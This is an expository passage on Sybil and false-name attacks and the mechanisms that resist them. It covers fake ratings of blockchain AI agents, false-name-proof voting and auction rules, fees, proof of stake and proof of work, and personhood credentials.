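A new blockchain account usually needs a little money for transaction fees, and the ledger records where that first money came from. To find Sybil accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments back from each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source.

| Chain | Reviewers | Ratings | Reviewers flagged | Ratings by flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these |
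|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 3,058 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 29,444 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 122,798 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

These percentages don't measure how many reviewers are Sybil accounts. Xiong and colleagues report no test of their method on accounts with known owners, so its error rate is unknown. Accounts with different owners can share a first funder, for example when two strangers withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange or when a company pays its customers' first fees. Zhang and colleagues are right to call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns.

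The method can also miss Sybil accounts, because owners can fund each one from a different source and because it excludes accounts whose first money came from a smart contract. Yet the study's most convincing case involves such accounts. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 never did anything again. Eighty independent customers would be very unlikely to behave this way.

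Even when one owner controls a group of accounts, their ratings may not be self-praise. On Ethereum, nine accounts with the same funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and nearly all the ratings were 100, which looks like promotion. But on BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 accounts produced about three-quarters of all ratings, covered 312 agents, and most often gave a 70. For agents on that chain that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings raised scores by a median of 9 points. A service that rates agents automatically from several accounts could produce this pattern, but its ratings would still mislead anyone who took them for 20 independent opinions.

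Even without the flags, there is a case against relying on these scores. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment agents there normally accept, so they can't have paid the agents they reviewed that way. Among agents on Base with traceable income, the median had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of moving a typical score past 90.

### Trading with oneself

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that anyone can verify. Reviewers can currently enter anything in the proof-of-payment field. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment and the same share of those that didn't.

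Verification would rule out invented payments, but not real payments between accounts with the same owner. If Ann's second account pays her agent $100, she still has the $100, less fees, and the ledger records a sale to a customer who can now leave a glowing review. Nearly all the ratings on Base with a traceable payment went through one escrow service, which holds the money until the work is done and deducts fees for the platform and an evaluator. If the fees total 5%, for example, $1,000 of fake sales costs Ann $50, or less if the evaluator is another of her accounts. Requiring payments therefore deters Ann only if the fees exceed what the fake reviews are worth to her.

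Owners of multiple accounts can also inflate trading volume in markets that publish or reward it. An owner who trades between two of their own accounts takes no risk, because one account's loss is the other's gain. If the market pays traders a bonus of 1% of their volume and charges them 0.5%, the owner can profit from these trades.

Self-trading can also undermine the dues that newcomers pay. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players are paired at random, so an owner with two accounts among 1,000 would seldom be paired with herself. In most markets, people choose whom they trade with, so Ann can have her new account pay its dues to her old one in sham trades, then trade with strangers as a veteran.

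If Ben counts only trust that reaches him through people he has dealt with, Ann's trades with herself add nothing to her score. But he also ignores the first honest sales of a new seller whose customers he doesn't know.

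## Rules that give no reason to use a second account

Entry fees, dues and slowly growing trust all burden honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats using new names. Another approach is to keep accounts free but change the rules so that a second account gains its owner nothing, and then nobody has to find out who owns which account. Such a rule exists for selling a single painting, and it involves no loss. In most other cases, the rule can't use information that would be useful if every account belonged to a different person, and the losses can be very large.

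### What the guarantee covers

Yokoo and colleagues call a mechanism false-name-proof if reporting honestly through one account, and leaving any others unused, is a dominant strategy for every owner. No other combination of accounts and reports can earn an owner more, whatever the other owners' accounts report. A false-name-proof mechanism is therefore also strategy-proof, since an owner can't gain by lying through a single account. Honest participants also never end up worse off for taking part, since staying away can't earn them more either.

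Mazorra Roig and Della Penna use a weaker definition, calling a mechanism Sybil-proof if a person can always earn at least as much with one account as with several, even if they have to lie. An ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, meets this definition because a bidder gains nothing by submitting a second, lower bid. But the auction isn't strategy-proof, because someone who values a painting at 100 does better to bid 70 than 100 if everybody else bids less than 70.

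Majority vote between two options, by contrast, is strategy-proof, and Conitzer and Yokoo add that no group of voters can gain by misreporting together. But Ann could still outvote Ben and Beth by using extra accounts.

A second-price auction for a single item is strategy-proof and false-name-proof, but it doesn't prevent collusion. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose only Ann and Ben want a painting, which is worth 100 to her and 90 to him. If both bid honestly, Ann wins and pays 90. A bid from a second account can't lower Ann's price, and would raise it if the bid were above 90. But Ben can lower her price to zero by not bidding. He would have lost anyway, so Ann can persuade him to stay out by paying him a small share of the 90 she saves.

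### Voting

One false-name-proof way to hold an election is to flip a coin and ignore the votes. The unanimity rule does slightly better. If every vote is for the same option, that option wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. Conitzer and Yokoo show why someone who prefers A has no use for a second vote under this rule:

- If nobody else votes for B, one honest vote is enough for A to win.
- If other people have voted for both options, the coin decides whatever this voter does.
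- If other people have voted only for B, one vote for A forces a coin flip, and further votes for A change nothing.

The drawback is that the size of a majority makes no difference. If 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. In a large election, the rule is hardly better than a coin flip. Even if only 1% of the population prefers B, the chance that 500 randomly chosen voters all prefer A is below 1%.

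No false-name-proof rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike can do better for the majority. In an election with one supporter each for options A and B, such a rule gives each option a 1/2 chance of winning. If A's supporter could raise A's chance by voting 100 times, they would have a reason to use extra accounts, so a false-name-proof rule must keep the chance at 1/2. Because the rule depends only on the votes cast, it must also give A a 1/2 chance when 100 different people cast those votes.

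*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) describes every rule, for any number of options, that treats all voters and all options alike and under which nobody gains by casting extra votes or by not voting. Each such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability, which may be zero. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. With ten options, even a favourite shared by all voters wins at most 20% of the time, because a random pair includes it only that often.

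Strategy-proofness alone is much less restrictive. Picking one vote at random and following it is strategy-proof, and if A has 100 supporters and B has one, A has a 99% chance of winning. But B's supporter could reduce that to 50% by opening 99 more accounts.

Organisers can avoid the coin by giving up equal treatment of the options. For example, a club could keep its present rules unless everyone who votes wants the change. Extra votes on either side then have no effect, because a single vote against the change blocks it. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite a similar result for groups that choose any number of items from a list. Under a few basic fairness conditions, one vote must be enough either to adopt an item or to block it.

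A default also helps when the options lie on a line and each person prefers options closer to their own favourite. Todo, in *Mechanism Design with Uncertainty*, calls the false-name-proof rules for this case target rules. Suppose an office has to choose a temperature and the default is 20 degrees. If some people want it colder and others want it warmer, it stays at 20. If everyone wants it warmer, the office can move to the lowest temperature requested. With requests for 21, 22 and 24 degrees, the result is 21. The median, 22, would be a better compromise and is strategy-proof, but the person who wants 24 could raise it to 24 with two more accounts.

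All of these limits assume that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) drops that assumption. Organisers still use ordinary vote counts. In the worldwide poll for the "New Seven Wonders of the World", people could vote online with an e-mail address or buy additional votes, but Conitzer and Yokoo point out that getting another e-mail address was much cheaper.

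### Auctions for several items

A combinatorial auction sells several items at once and lets people bid on packages. This helps bidders who value the items more together, such as a phone company that needs radio licences in neighbouring regions. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to packages. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total bid, and each winner pays what their presence costs the other bidders, measured by those bidders' own bids.

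Conitzer and Yokoo give an example with two items. Ann values the pair at 80, Ben values it at 100, and neither has any use for a single item. If both bid honestly, Ben wins and pays 80.

Now Ann uses one account to bid 80 for the first item and another to bid 80 for the second. The bids total 160, which beats Ben's 100, so both accounts win. Without Ann's first account, Ben would win the pair, and the other bidders would get a total value of 100. With it, they get 80, the second account's bid. The first account therefore pays the difference, 20, and so does the second. Ann gets the pair for 40 and has a surplus of 40, although Ben values the pair more.

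The trick works because each account's bid makes the other account seem almost harmless. If Ann had bid higher, offering 100 from each account, the other bidders would have got 100 with or without either account, so she would have paid nothing.

A second account can also let a bidder pay less for something they would have won anyway. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values each of two items at 7 and both at 14, and a rival offers 12 for the pair. If the first bidder bids honestly, they win both items for 12, but if they split the bid between two accounts, they pay 5 for each item, or 10 in total.

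Conitzer and Yokoo describe another trick, in which one account wins and then disappears. Ben bids 100 for a pair of items and Beth bids 40 for the first. Ann wants only the second, which is worth 20 to her. If she bid honestly, her 20 and Beth's 40 would lose to Ben's 100. Instead, she bids 100 for the first item from one account and 60 for the second from another. Both accounts win, and the first owes 40 while the second owes nothing. Ann takes the second item for free and abandons the first account without paying. The usual definition of false-name-proofness assumes that winners pay, so it doesn't cover this trick, but most of the standard false-name-proof auctions prevent it too.

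### When the standard auction is safe

VCG is false-name-proof if extra items become less useful the more items people already have. Let V(S) be the highest total value that a group of bidders can get from a set of items S. The condition, called submodularity, is that for every group of bidders and any two sets S and T,

V(S) + V(T) ≥ V(S ∪ T) + V(S ∩ T).

S ∪ T contains every item in at least one of the sets, and S ∩ T contains the items in both. Ben's values violate the condition because each item alone is worth nothing to him and the pair is worth 100, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 100. An auction of identical items is safe if each further item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The bids also have to satisfy the condition, since a bidder who misstates their values could give someone else a reason to use a second account.

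Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2006) prove in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* that Ann can't gain from false names if the combined values of all the other bidders are submodular, whatever her own values are. The combined values can fail this condition even when each rival's values are submodular. This limits the result's use, as does the fact that people often hold combinatorial auctions because some items are worth more together.

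Yokoo and colleagues prove that, in general, an auction can't be false-name-proof if it always gives the items to those who value them most. Their proof uses three situations with two items. In each, Ben values the pair at 12 and a single item at nothing.

In the first situation, Ann values only the first item and Beth only the second, each at 10. They should win, since their total of 20 is more than 12. Ann would still win if she valued her item at only slightly more than 2, and the auction couldn't then charge her more than that. So it can't charge her more than about 2 when her value is 10 either, because she would otherwise claim the lower value. The same goes for Beth.

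In the second situation, Beth is absent and Ann values each item at 10 and the pair at 20. She should win both. If the auction charged her more than about 4 for the pair, she could open a second account, imitate the bids from the first situation and pay about 2 for each item.

In the third situation, Ann values each item at only 5 and the pair at 10, so Ben should win. But she can claim to value each at 10, as in the second situation, and get both for about 4. Lying earns her about 6 instead of nothing. An auction that picks the right winners in all three situations therefore has to reward either lying or using a second account.

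### How much value a safe auction can lose

Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, work out how large the loss can be. With m different items, no false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than

2/(m+1)

of the highest possible total value. This is 67% for two items, 18% for ten and 2% for a hundred. The result covers auctions that make no random choices and treat all bidders and all items alike. It also assumes that someone who wins everything still does so after the seller adds an item that nobody else wants. Iwasaki and colleagues consider this a mild condition and say that all existing false-name-proof auctions satisfy it.

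In the worst case for ten items, Ben offers 100 for all ten, Ann offers 99 for the first, and nine other people each offer 49 for a different one of the rest. The bids for single items add up to 540, but the auction has to give everything to Ben. If only Ben and Ann bid, Ben must win. If one added bid of 49 for another item could change this, nobody could be sure that it didn't come from Ann. She could bid 99 for each of the two items from two accounts, pay at most 49 for each, and keep the one that is worth 99 to her. The auction therefore has to disregard the bids of 49 even when nine real people send them.

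The simplest auction that gives bidders no reason to use a second account sells all the items as one package, at the second-highest bid for the package. With m items, this guarantees only 1/m of the possible value. If one person offers 100 for all ten items and ten people offer 99 for one each, the auction achieves a value of 100 out of a possible 990. Another rule, which sets fixed minimum prices, can't guarantee any share of the possible value, because an item stays unsold if its only bid falls just short of the minimum.

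The Minimal Bundle auction improves on the simple package sale by giving winners only what they need. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, five people bid on four items:

| Bidder | Wants | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 100 | wins, pays 70 |
| 2 | C and D | 80 | wins, pays 70 |
| 3 | B and D | 70 | loses |
| 4 | C | 60 | loses |
| 5 | A | 50 | loses |

Bidder 1, the highest bidder, gets A and B. The next-highest bidder gets C and D, because that package doesn't overlap with the first. Each pays 70, which is bidder 3's bid and the highest rival bid for a package that overlaps with theirs. If bidder 1 bought A and B from separate accounts, they would pay 50 for A and 70 for B, or 120 in total.

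A package must never cost more than its parts would cost in total if separate accounts bought them. Todo reports that he and his colleagues turned this condition into an exact test, and that two published auctions failed it, although researchers had believed them to be false-name-proof.

Iwasaki and colleagues also designed an auction that reaches the limit of 2/(m+1) if each bidder wants only one particular package. It sells either the whole collection to one bidder or single items to at most two bidders. If there are two winners, each must pay at least half of the highest bid for the whole collection. If Ann tried her trick from the first VCG example, her two accounts would pay 50 each, a total of 100 for a pair she values at 80.

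These percentages describe the worst case, and an ordinary auction may lose much less. But an auctioneer who can't rule out the worst case can't guarantee a better result.

### Two results from 2026

The impossibility theorem depends on items that are worth more together. Auctions of a divisible good, such as a quantity of a digital token, avoid that problem, but their bidders often have limited budgets. The adaptive clinching auction, which Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan introduced in 2008, is a standard way to handle those limits. The price rises gradually, and whenever a bidder's rivals can no longer afford everything that is left, that bidder buys, or "clinches", the difference at the current price.

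Suppose 10 units are left, Ann can afford 8 at the current price, and the other bidders together can afford 7. Ann clinches 3 units. If she had split her budget equally between two accounts, each account's rivals could afford 11 units, the other bidders' 7 plus her other account's 4. Neither account would clinch anything until the price rose.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*, prove that a bidder never gains by splitting into several accounts in this auction, whatever values the accounts report, as long as their declared budgets add up to no more than the bidder's true budget. The auctioneer can enforce this condition by requiring every account to deposit its budget in advance. The protection doesn't reduce efficiency, because no further trade among the bidders would benefit some of them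 without harming others.

The same paper extends the method to automated market makers, programs that hold two digital tokens and trade them at a price set by a formula. The protection then also covers whoever decides the order of the trades, but the researchers had to accept a weaker form of efficiency. They prove that without the limit on budgets, no rule that avoids random choices can combine honest bidding with this weaker efficiency, even if nobody has a second account.

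Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sales that spread through a social network in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions*. The seller knows only a few potential buyers and rewards them for inviting others. An obvious Sybil attack is for a buyer to invite a second account of their own. Earlier research had found that if a rule of this kind makes no random choices, never costs the seller money and is Sybil-proof, the item can go to someone who values it arbitrarily little compared with the buyer who values it most.

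Choosing the winner at random removes this limit. In one example, the seller knows only Ann, who invites Ben, who invites Beth, who invites Carl. They value the item at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Earlier rules give it to Ann, for a value of 0.2. The new rule gives each person after Ann a chance of winning equal to the amount by which their bid exceeds the highest bid before them, and Ann gets the remaining chance. Ann wins with probability 0.2, Beth with 0.2 and Carl with 0.6, so the average value is 0.72. A winner other than Ann pays Ann the average of their own bid and the previous highest, which is 0.3 for Beth and 0.7 for Carl.

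Ann's expected gain from this sale is 0.52 if she is honest. If she places a fake buyer with a bid of 0.4 behind herself, Beth can no longer win, and Ann loses the payments she would have received from Beth. Her expected gain falls to 0.50.

The seller earns nothing under this simple version. A version for general networks brings in some revenue and can also be Sybil-proof. Making it resistant to collusion reduces that revenue, and the Sybil-proof version for several items does not guarantee efficiency.

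### A reward that shrinks as accounts arrive

When accounts share a reward R equally, owners race to open more of them. To stop the race, each additional account must cut the payment per account at least in half, as in the Sybil-commitment games, because otherwise two accounts would earn their owner more than one. If a single account gets the whole reward, each of n accounts can get at most

R/2ⁿ⁻¹.

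A rule that pays exactly this much also gives an actor no reason to use more than two accounts. Two accounts earn the same total as one, three earn three-quarters as much, and four earn half as much. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no Sybil-proof rule based only on the number of accounts can pay out more.

But the total payment is nR/2ⁿ⁻¹, which soon becomes tiny as n grows. The following table compares it with R/n, the amount owners have left in the race after paying for their accounts. The reward is 10, and every participant has one account under the shrinking rule.

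| Participants | Payment to each under the shrinking rule | Total paid | Left after the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |

Under this rule, half of the reward is lost with four participants, and 98% with ten. With seven or more, the participants would be better off with the race that the rule prevents. The expected loss is the same if the reward is a single object that can't be divided. Each of the n accounts then has a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of winning it, and with ten participants there is a 98% chance that nobody does.

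The organiser could keep the part that the system doesn't pay out, but would then have a reason to open fake accounts. With four real participants, one fake account would cut the organiser's bill from 5 to 2.5. The participants have to trust the organiser not to do this, or insist that the unpaid part goes to someone with no influence over the count.

The rule also doesn't protect participants from spite. If accounts are free, an owner earns as much with two accounts as with one, but the second account halves everyone else's payment. With three extra accounts, a malicious participant can cut the others' payments to an eighth while losing only half of their own. False-name-proofness guarantees that extra accounts don't benefit their owner, but they can still harm other participants.

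Dividing something that people value differently, such as a cake with several flavours, is no easier. Todo describes a false-name-proof method that leaves nobody envious, but each person's share again shrinks exponentially with the number of participants. He and his colleagues avoided that loss only by accepting a weaker form of false-name-proofness.

The shrinking rule must work without information about how many people are taking part. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that if the participants know how many of them there are, other Sybil-proof rules can pay out nearly the whole reward. These rules divide the reward according to the money participants commit rather than the number of accounts they use.

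### When it is better to tolerate false names

If a rule that is safe against false names can lose more value than the manipulation would, an organiser may do better to keep the ordinary rule and accept some false names. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014) make this case for VCG in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, reasoning that an auctioneer who wants the items to go to the bidders who value them most has no interest in honest bidding for its own sake.

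They look at auctions in which items are worth more together, but only up to a point. An item may add at most α times as much value to a larger collection as to a smaller one. They prove that any Nash equilibrium then achieves at least

1/(1+α)

of the highest possible value, even if all bidders use false names. This assumes that nobody bids more than the items are worth to them and that the bids respect the same limit α. If only one bidder uses false names, the guarantee holds even when that bidder ignores both restrictions.

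In one of their examples, Ben values one radio licence at 1 billion dollars and two at 8 billion. The second licence adds 7 billion, so α is 7. Ann values one licence at 4 billion and has no use for another. If both bid honestly, Ben wins both licences. But if Ann bids 8 billion for each licence from two accounts, she wins both for 1 billion each and has a surplus of 2 billion. The total value falls from 8 billion to 4 billion. This is a serious loss, but the guarantee would allow the value to fall to 1 billion, an eighth of the original.

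Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta compare their guarantee with the false-name-proof auctions known at the time, which can achieve as little as 1/m of the possible value even when a collection is worth the sum of its parts. If α is 2, VCG guarantees a third of the possible value, which is better once there are at least four items. The limit of 2/(m+1) is a less suitable comparison because its proof uses a bidder who values only the full collection. No finite α covers such a bidder, so VCG has no guarantee in that case either. For example, if Ben values a pair at 100 and a single item at nothing, Ann can value the pair at 1, bid 100 for each item from two accounts, and win both for free.

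The argument also covers only the total value. In the first VCG example, Ann's false names reduced that value from 100 to 80, but they halved the seller's income and left Ben with nothing. A government that sells licences may accept this if it cares only about their use, but a private seller probably wouldn't. The guarantee applies only if the bidders reach an equilibrium, and with false names there may not be one.

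Another reason to keep VCG is that splitting a bid can backfire. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies auctions of two identical items in which each bidder wants either one item or both. Suppose Ann values the pair at 100. If her only rival offers 80 for the pair, she pays 80 with one account and 60 if she splits her bid between two. But if the rival offers 40 for a single item, she pays 40 with one account and 80 with two, because each account must outbid the rival separately.

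If Ann doesn't know which rival she faces, she has to weigh a saving of 20 against a loss of 40, so she should bid honestly if the chance that the rival wants a single item is more than 1/3. Gafni and colleagues prove that when two bidders' values come from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, honest bidding from one account is an equilibrium if each bidder wants a single item with a probability of at least 2/3. VCG then gives the items to those who value them most, and nobody has to give up anything for protection against false names.

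With three or more bidders, no threshold below 1 works for every distribution of values. Gafni and colleagues find thresholds well below 1 for several common distributions, but these rise with the number of bidders. This is surprising, because two bids are harder to fit around many rivals, which might be expected to make false names less useful.

This approach requires more of bidders than a false-name-proof rule does. They need a reasonable idea of what their rivals want and must expect them to bid honestly. They also need to know how many rivals they have, since the 2/3 threshold holds for exactly two bidders. In a pseudonymous auction, they couldn't learn that number even from a complete list of the accounts.

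## Limiting accounts by price or by proof of personhood

Rules that make a second account useless often waste much of the value they should distribute. An organiser can instead make extra accounts harder to get by charging for every account or checking that each belongs to a different person.

### Setting a fee

A fee deters a player from opening a second account if it exceeds what the account would add to the player's earnings. Suppose four people with one account each share a reward of 10 equally, so each gets 2.5. If Ann opens a second account, she has two of the five accounts and gets 4. The second account adds 1.5, so she loses money on it if the fee is above 1.5, and each further account would add even less.

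The organiser can't tell first accounts from second ones, so everybody has to pay the fee for each account. With a fee of 1.5, each honest participant keeps only 1 of their 2.5. In a group of n people, a second account adds (n−1)/(n+1) times an honest participant's share, so the fee must be at least that fraction of the share to deter people from opening one. This is 60% for four people, 82% for ten and 98% for a hundred. Participants are still better off than in the race to open accounts, because together they keep 2R/(n+1) of a reward R, compared with R/n after the race.

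An organiser who doesn't know how many people will come has to set a fee high enough to deter second accounts at any turnout. If a reward of 10 is split equally among accounts, a fee of 1.70 is enough. But it also limits the group to five people, because a sixth would pay 1.70 for a share of 1.67.

A fee is much less of a burden when most of an account's value comes from something its owner needs only once. Someone who values posting in a forum at 50 a year, and a second vote in its polls at 1, will pay a fee of 2 for a first account but not for a second.

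Fees exclude anyone who values taking part at less than the fee, whether because they are poor or only mildly interested. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, estimates that $10 is nearly five hours' median income in Russia and fourteen hours' in Indonesia.

### Where the fee goes

If the organiser adds the fees to the reward and splits the total equally among the accounts, the fees cancel out. With a reward of 10 and four accounts paying 1.5 each, the total is 16, and each account gets 4, or 2.5 after the fee. If Ann, who holds one of these accounts, opens a fifth, the total is 17.5, and her two accounts get 7, or 4 after two fees. Her gain from the second account is still 1.5, whatever the fee.

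A deposit that the owner gets back on closing the account costs only the use of the money until then. At 5% interest a year, a deposit of 1.5 costs less than 0.01 a month. The deposit would have to be 30 to cost Ann 1.5 over a year. Deposits deter more if owners lose them for breaking the rules, but then somebody has to catch the offenders. Deposits also exclude people without savings.

An organiser who keeps the fees earns more when people open more accounts, so it has little reason to stop them. It can also open its own accounts for free, because it pays the fees to itself. Burning (destroying) the fees removes most of this temptation. In a cryptocurrency, burning makes the remaining coins scarcer, which benefits everyone who holds them, so an organiser with a large holding still gets part of its own fee back.

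Requiring computing work for each account needs no payment system, but it wastes electricity and favours owners of efficient machines. CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out programs, require attention instead. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that CAPTCHAs can stop a program from registering thousands of accounts, but a person can still register a few by hand, which is often enough to swing a vote or an auction. CAPTCHAs also stop working once programs can solve them. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* therefore treats them as a way to influence how many identities voters use, and looks for statistical methods to judge whether the election result is still correct.

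### Voting when extra votes cost something

If extra votes are free, a safe voting rule can do little better than flip a coin when voters disagree. Wagman and Conitzer show that even a small cost makes much better rules possible. In their model, the first vote is free, because everyone already has one account, and each further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter.

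Their rule for two options lets an option win if it gets all the votes. Otherwise, the leading option wins with probability

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. With c = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning, two votes give 80%, three give 95%, and four make it certain.

In the small election, B leads by two votes to one, so Ann's favourite has a 35% chance of winning. A second vote from her would tie the election and raise that chance to 50%. The gain is worth 0.15 to her, exactly what the vote costs, so she has no reason to cast it.

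No false-name-proof rule that treats both options alike and never punishes people for voting can favour the majority more strongly than this one. Such a rule must give each option a 50% chance in a tie. Each extra vote can then raise an option's chance by at most c, the price of a vote, or somebody would buy one. With 100 supporters against one, the majority wins half the time if votes are free and always wins if c is 0.01.

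Large elections are rarely close enough for the rule to choose the winner partly at random. If c is 0.1 and each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, the rule picks the less popular option in about 9% of elections with 101 voters and 3% with 1,001. Wagman and Conitzer prove that this share approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

The weakness of this rule is that c depends on how much winning is worth to each voter. If an extra e-mail address costs 10 cents, c is 0.1 for someone who would pay $1 to win, but 0.0001 for a company that expects to earn $1,000 from winning. To be safe against the company, the rule can't make a win certain until one side leads by 5,000 votes. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the analysis to arbitrary costs, but an organiser still has to know what the costs are.

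Voters who share the cost of extra votes are a bigger problem. Suppose A and B have two supporters each and an extra vote costs c = 0.15. If both of A's supporters cast a second vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter pays 0.15 and gains 0.30. To prevent this, a rule has to respond less to each extra vote as the number of supporters grows. If k people can split the cost of a vote, that vote may raise their chance of winning by at most c/k.

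In large elections, the best rule that meets this condition gives the majority's choice little advantage. With c = 0.1, an option with twice as many supporters as its rival wins only about 57% of the time. So a small cost protects a vote against people who act alone, but not against organised groups.

### Influence in proportion to a scarce resource

An organiser can also give accounts rewards or influence in proportion to something scarce that they contribute, such as computing power or money. Splitting a contribution across several accounts then doesn't change a participant's total share. If Ann contributes 40 of 100 units, she gets 40% whether she uses one account or divides the units among four.

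Bitcoin uses a method called proof of work. Machines called miners search for the solution to a puzzle by trial and error, and whoever finds it first adds the next block of transactions to the record and collects a reward. A miner's chance of being first is proportional to its computing power. Under proof of stake, participants deposit currency instead. Ethereum, for example, requires 32 ether for each validator, an account that helps confirm transactions, so someone with 320 ether can run ten. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) describes rewards proportional to the blocks a participant contributes as arguably the most common kind in blockchains.

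Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked whether any other way of sharing the reward would do as well. They set five requirements:

- No miner has to pay anything to the system.
- The system pays out the whole reward.
- Shares depend on computing power and not on the names of the accounts.
- No miner gains by splitting its power among several accounts.
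- If miners merge and share their reward in proportion to their power, at least one of them doesn't gain.

They prove that the proportional rule is the only one that meets all five if miners care only about their average reward. To see why, imagine m accounts with one unit of computing power each. They are identical, so each gets 1/m of the reward. Now combine h of these units in one account. If it got less than h/m, its owner would split it up again. If it got more, h separate miners with one unit each would all gain by merging. So it must get exactly h/m. The same argument works for each further account.

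Other rules fail at least one requirement. If shares are proportional to the square of computing power, miners can gain by merging but not by splitting. Two of three equal miners would raise their joint share from 2/3 to 4/5. If shares are proportional to the square root, miners can gain by splitting instead. A miner with 4 units of computing power who faces one rival of the same size gets half the reward with one account and two-thirds with four accounts of 1 unit each. More rules become possible if the system may keep part of the reward, for example by paying out only half and dividing that in proportion to computing power.

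A Sybil-proof rule based only on the number of accounts soon has to withhold almost all of the reward. The proportional rule can pay out the whole reward because Ann can't create computing power by opening accounts. However, the theorem takes each miner's power as given. Miners who can buy more power compete by adding machines, just as owners compete by opening accounts when each account gets an equal share. The proportional rule removes the reason to split into several accounts, but four equally efficient miners competing for a reward of 10 would still spend about 7.5 between them.

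It also gives the rich more influence. Suppose the small election gave one vote for every $100 deposited. If Ann deposits $300, while Ben and Beth can afford only $100 each, A wins by three votes to two, and Ann doesn't need a second account. This may be fair when a system is paying people for what they invested, but in an election it lets one person outvote two, which a ban on Sybil accounts should prevent.

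Miners who dislike risk also have a reason to combine their computing power. Bitcoin gives each reward to a single winner, and Chen and colleagues mention an expected wait of twenty years for a first reward as a reason to join a mining pool, whose members combine their power and share their rewards. In 2019, the largest pool had about 20% of Bitcoin's computing power. Chen and colleagues prove that when miners dislike risk, no rule that gives the whole reward to one winner can treat accounts alike and prevent both splitting and merging, unless it never pays anyone. If a rule prevents splitting, two small miners who merge win at least as often as the two did in total before, and each prefers frequent half rewards to less frequent full ones. Dividing every reward among all miners would remove this reason to pool.

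### One credential per person

Personhood credentials are meant to give Ann exactly as many votes as Ben, however rich she is, which a price on accounts can't do. An issuer gives each person only one credential. As with Friedman and Resnick's unreplaceable names, the holder can show that an account belongs to a person without revealing which person. Typically, the credential generates a different pseudonym for each website but always the same one for a given website. A site can then reject a second registration by the same person, but two sites can't link their accounts to the same visitor.

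Such credentials have drawn new attention because AI can now pass for a person in many online settings. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses the value of tools that show who is a real person online while protecting people's privacy. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, the University of Oxford and some twenty other organisations.

The hard part is making sure that nobody gets two credentials. An issuer can check official documents, but this excludes people who have none and lets the issuer decide whom to refuse.

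Another method uses biometrics. World ID, formerly part of a project named Worldcoin, scans a person's irises with a device called the Orb, turns the scan into a code, and checks that no similar code is already in its registry. Worldcoin reported more than three million participants by the end of 2023. Wrongful rejections become more likely as a registry grows, because each newcomer is compared with more people. If two people match by mistake once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer has a 0.3% chance of wrongful rejection from a registry of three million and a 63% chance from a registry of a billion. People also can't replace their irises if somebody steals the data. Worldcoin's white paper predicts that determined attackers will fool or compromise the Orb.

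People can also vouch for one another. To join Proof of Humanity, applicants submit a video and a deposit, and an existing member must vouch for them. Other members then have several days to object, and an online court decides disputes.

Other methods rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. At a pseudonym party, people gather in person at an agreed time, and each leaves with one anonymous token. Conitzer tried to replace the meeting with memory tests that people could pass once but would find confusing the second time. In experiments, these tests were far too unreliable for practical use.

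In 2026, proof-of-personhood schemes still had no common standard. World ID was expanding that April and was marketed as proof of being human for the AI era. But a credential shows only that a person obtained it, and that person can then let an AI agent use it to post and vote in their name.

A credential could still be useful for AI agents. If Ann runs ten agents, all ten could show that the same anonymous person runs them, and a site could give them one shared vote. Systems for identifying agents are at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final. Some of these standards let an agent register an identity, and one adds a risk score from 0 to 100, but registration alone doesn't show how many other agents the owner has.

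### Checking only some of the accounts

Checking everybody's identity is expensive and ends anonymity. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) proposes instead that the organiser collect the votes or bids first, then check only the accounts that could have changed the result.

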